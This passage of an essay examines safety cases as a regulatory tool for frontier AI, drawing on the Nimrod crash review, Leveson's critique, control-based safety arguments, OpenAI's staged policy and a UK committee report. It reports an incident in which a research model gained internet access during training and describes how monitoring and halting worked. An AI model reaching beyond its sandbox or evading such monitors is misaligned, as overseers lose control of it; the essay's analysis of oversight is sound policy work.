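The other components expose different faults. A list of threat models might omit employees who already have a password. The specialists' average rating might hide that two of the eight thought the exercises unrealistic, perhaps because novices had two days for an attack that a real criminal could spend months on. The elicitation record is fairly reassuring here, since the third week of work added only one point, but a different technique might still add ten.

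A regulator can use conditions of validity, which the EU's Code also requires, to know when to stop relying on the developer's conclusion, and a table of test scores has no real equivalent.

### The Nimrod: a safety case for an aircraft everyone thought was safe

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot pipe near one of the tanks, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

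BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years, and it was supposed to find this kind of flaw. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate why it had not, and in his 2009 review he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

The main fault was people's attitude to the work. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became an exercise in documenting what everyone involved already believed. BAE's staff did list the danger of fuel meeting a hot pipe in that part of the aircraft, but they rated it improbable, partly because they were wrong about how often the fuel system leaked.

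An aircraft's long record without an accident is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, as is a decade without an AI catastrophe. The record is even less useful if the aircraft changed during those years, as the Nimrod did when engineers added air-to-air refuelling.

The safety case was also unfinished. When BAE presented its work as complete, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE had deliberately not told its customer how much was unfinished. The Ministry's project team and QinetiQ, which was meant to provide independent advice, both accepted the work without examining it properly.

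Here a single figure would have been more useful than hundreds of pages. If the first page had given the number of unresolved hazards, the Ministry could hardly have signed off the safety case. But a summary of BAE's conclusion would have been worse than useless, because it would have repeated the assumption that the aircraft was safe and left out the errors that might have revealed the problem.

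Haddon-Cave thought many other military safety cases had similar faults. They were too long, used obscure language, hid important hazards among trivial ones and relied on outside consultants instead of the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and wanted them to be succinct, proportionate and easy to understand, with as few documents as possible. His recommendations are some of the best support from any industry for short reports. But he wanted less documentation so that readers could find the hazards, which a one-line verdict would not let them do.

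### Leveson's objection and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the format itself makes such failures more likely. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects honest people as well as dishonest ones. Leveson would instead have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

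She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, requires objective evidence that critical parts and work meet set standards. The Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the programme. This record shows that a safety case isn't the only way to get good results, though it doesn't prove that the Navy's method is superior, since the Navy also has a strict safety culture and a large budget.

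Defenders of safety cases have tried to build Leveson's approach into them. One way is to require counterarguments, as Delaney and colleagues propose for reports on internal AI use. In an early paper on AI safety cases, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest that regulators also consider a separate "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. A risk case would probably work best if a different team wrote it, because a team that wants to release a model can easily choose objections it already knows how to answer.

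Another remedy is to state defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it. In the cyberattack example, "real attackers have more time than our volunteers did" is a defeater. The developer could try to remove it with a longer trial, or leave it unresolved and explain why the risk is acceptable. The Nimrod's open hazards were much like unresolved defeaters, and writing them down achieved nothing because nobody had to deal with them before sign-off. A regulator could require the first page of a case to give the number of unresolved defeaters and name the manager who accepted each one.

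Independent reviewers can catch mistakes that a safety case's writers share. British nuclear operators have their own assessors review important safety cases, separately from the staff who wrote them, before inspectors see them. Independence alone doesn't guarantee much, since the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. It would help if reviewers listed the evidence they examined, what they tried to disprove and what they still doubted, which QinetiQ would have had difficulty doing.

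None of these measures removes the bias entirely, and each makes the safety case longer. They still seem worthwhile, because without them a regulator may learn little more from a long, detailed case than that the company believes its product is safe.

### From oil platforms to AI models

Two papers from 2024 did much to bring safety cases into the debate about AI. Clymer and colleagues set out four kinds of argument that a developer could make:

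- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe
- controls would prevent it from causing one
- the model is trustworthy, even though it would be able to cause one
- a credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe

These arguments need different evidence. A low score on a hacking test supports the first but has little bearing on the third. As models improve, developers can no longer make the first argument and must rely on the others. Anthropic and OpenAI already rely more on safeguards than on their models' inability when they argue that the risk from biological weapons is controlled. A law that required only capability scores would therefore collect less and less of the relevant evidence, while a law that required developers to argue that their models are safe would still apply when the argument changed.

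The other paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) by Buhl and colleagues, starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. The principle covers development as well as release, which matters for models that a company uses for months before selling them, or never sells.

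In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that developers submit a case before they train a model. It would contain evidence about the model's expected capabilities and risks, and about the developer's information security and testing plans. Regulators might eventually have to approve training runs in advance, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Belfield expects little extra work for companies, since they already plan expensive training runs carefully.

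Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so forecasts would make up much of the evidence. But a regulator could check those forecasts after training, much as bank supervisors backtest a bank's figures. If a developer predicted that its model would solve 20 to 30 percent of a set of hacking exercises and the model solved 60 percent, the original safety case would no longer justify going ahead.

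### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to adopt the idea after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI called these "an aspirational north star". It doubted that AI safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

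OpenAI set out its wider policy, which includes safety cases, in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. The policy divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

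The argument for safety has to change from stage to stage, and a single document with one verdict would hide the differences. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring it, because the company doesn't think training methods alone can yet ensure good behaviour. Once staff use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's behaviour and on classifiers. After release, OpenAI also investigates how customers have used the model.

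A recent incident shows why it helps to divide a claim into parts. On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access during training. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

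The 35 seconds would support only part of a claim that OpenAI can stop a misbehaving model in time. The company would also have to show how quickly it detects a problem and how quickly someone decides to act. In September, most of the delay came between the start of the review and the halt. OpenAI has since made the halt automatic when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Subtler misbehaviour may still need a human decision, so a good safety case would include separate evidence for those cases.

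OpenAI decides whether its cases are good enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. The company has also started to host researchers from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, who will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. These researchers may well find faults that OpenAI's staff have missed, but unlike HSE's inspectors, they can't refuse to accept a case.

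### What British MPs found missing

Britain helped to pioneer safety cases but has no law that requires one for a frontier AI model. On the day OpenAI published its policy, a committee of MPs listed ten gaps in the country's AI rules, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Several of them are powers or standards that HSE has offshore:

| What a regulator needs | Offshore oil and gas | Frontier AI in Britain |
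|---|---|---|
| A standard for acceptable risk | As low as reasonably practicable | No defined thresholds |
| Access | Inspectors can visit the platform. | Developers cooperate voluntarily. |
| Independent verification | Operators must arrange it for safety-critical equipment. | No requirement |
| Evidence before use | HSE must accept a safety case. | No requirement |
| Power to stop | Inspectors can prohibit dangerous work. | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

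AISI tests many frontier models, but it isn't a regulator. The MPs warn that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about incidents. A developer also doesn't have to act if AISI's safety assessment differs from its own. In the cyberattack example, AISI could tell the developer that 60 people per group were too few, and the developer could still release the model.

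The committee makes recommendations on each gap. It sensibly treats evidence before release and independent verification as separate matters, because the Nimrod's safety case was evidence that nobody verified. It also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. The developer in the example made that decision itself when it judged an increase of up to five percentage points in successful attackers to be immaterial. The government's threshold might be no better informed, but every developer would have to show that it met the same one.

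The committee thinks Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, so verification could also bring some economic benefit. But most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could require a safety case before a company sells a model to British customers, though it would struggle to get one for a model that a company used only in its California offices.

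### The whole case, a summary or selected components

An inspector who has the whole case can trace any claim down to its evidence. This is most useful where officials must decide whether to accept the case, as HSE does, because they can't responsibly approve an argument they haven't seen. They also need enough time to read it and enough confidence to reject it. The Ministry of Defence had the Nimrod reports but neither took enough time to read them nor rejected them.

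Selected components are shorter and easier to compare. A regulator could compare ten developers' threat models and notice that only one had omitted attacks by employees. It could also ask why one company had spent three days on elicitation and another three weeks. But a component may make little sense without the argument around it, as the trial results would without the five-point limit.

A regulator could instead ask for an outline of the case, perhaps ten pages long, with every claim, the argument for it and a one-line description of the evidence. The outline would also list unresolved defeaters, the conditions under which the case holds and the names of those who challenged it. The developer would keep the full evidence, and officials could demand to see it for any claim. Officials should choose which claims to examine, some based on how much harm would follow if they were false and others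 at random.

Spot-checking safety cases would take fewer people than reading them in full. Suppose 12 developers each submit four cases or updates a year. If officials spend one person-week on each outline and three more on the evidence for a few claims, the total is 192 person-weeks a year, or the work of four or five people. They would miss some errors in the claims they didn't examine, so a regulator with the power to block a release should probably read the whole case for the most capable models.

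A short summary is enough for most of the public if it includes the main unresolved doubts as well as the verdict. Developers could also publish most of their conditions of validity without helping an attacker or a competitor. If a company had said that its case would no longer hold once it gave a model new tools, and then launched those tools, any customer or journalist could ask for evidence that it had revised the case.
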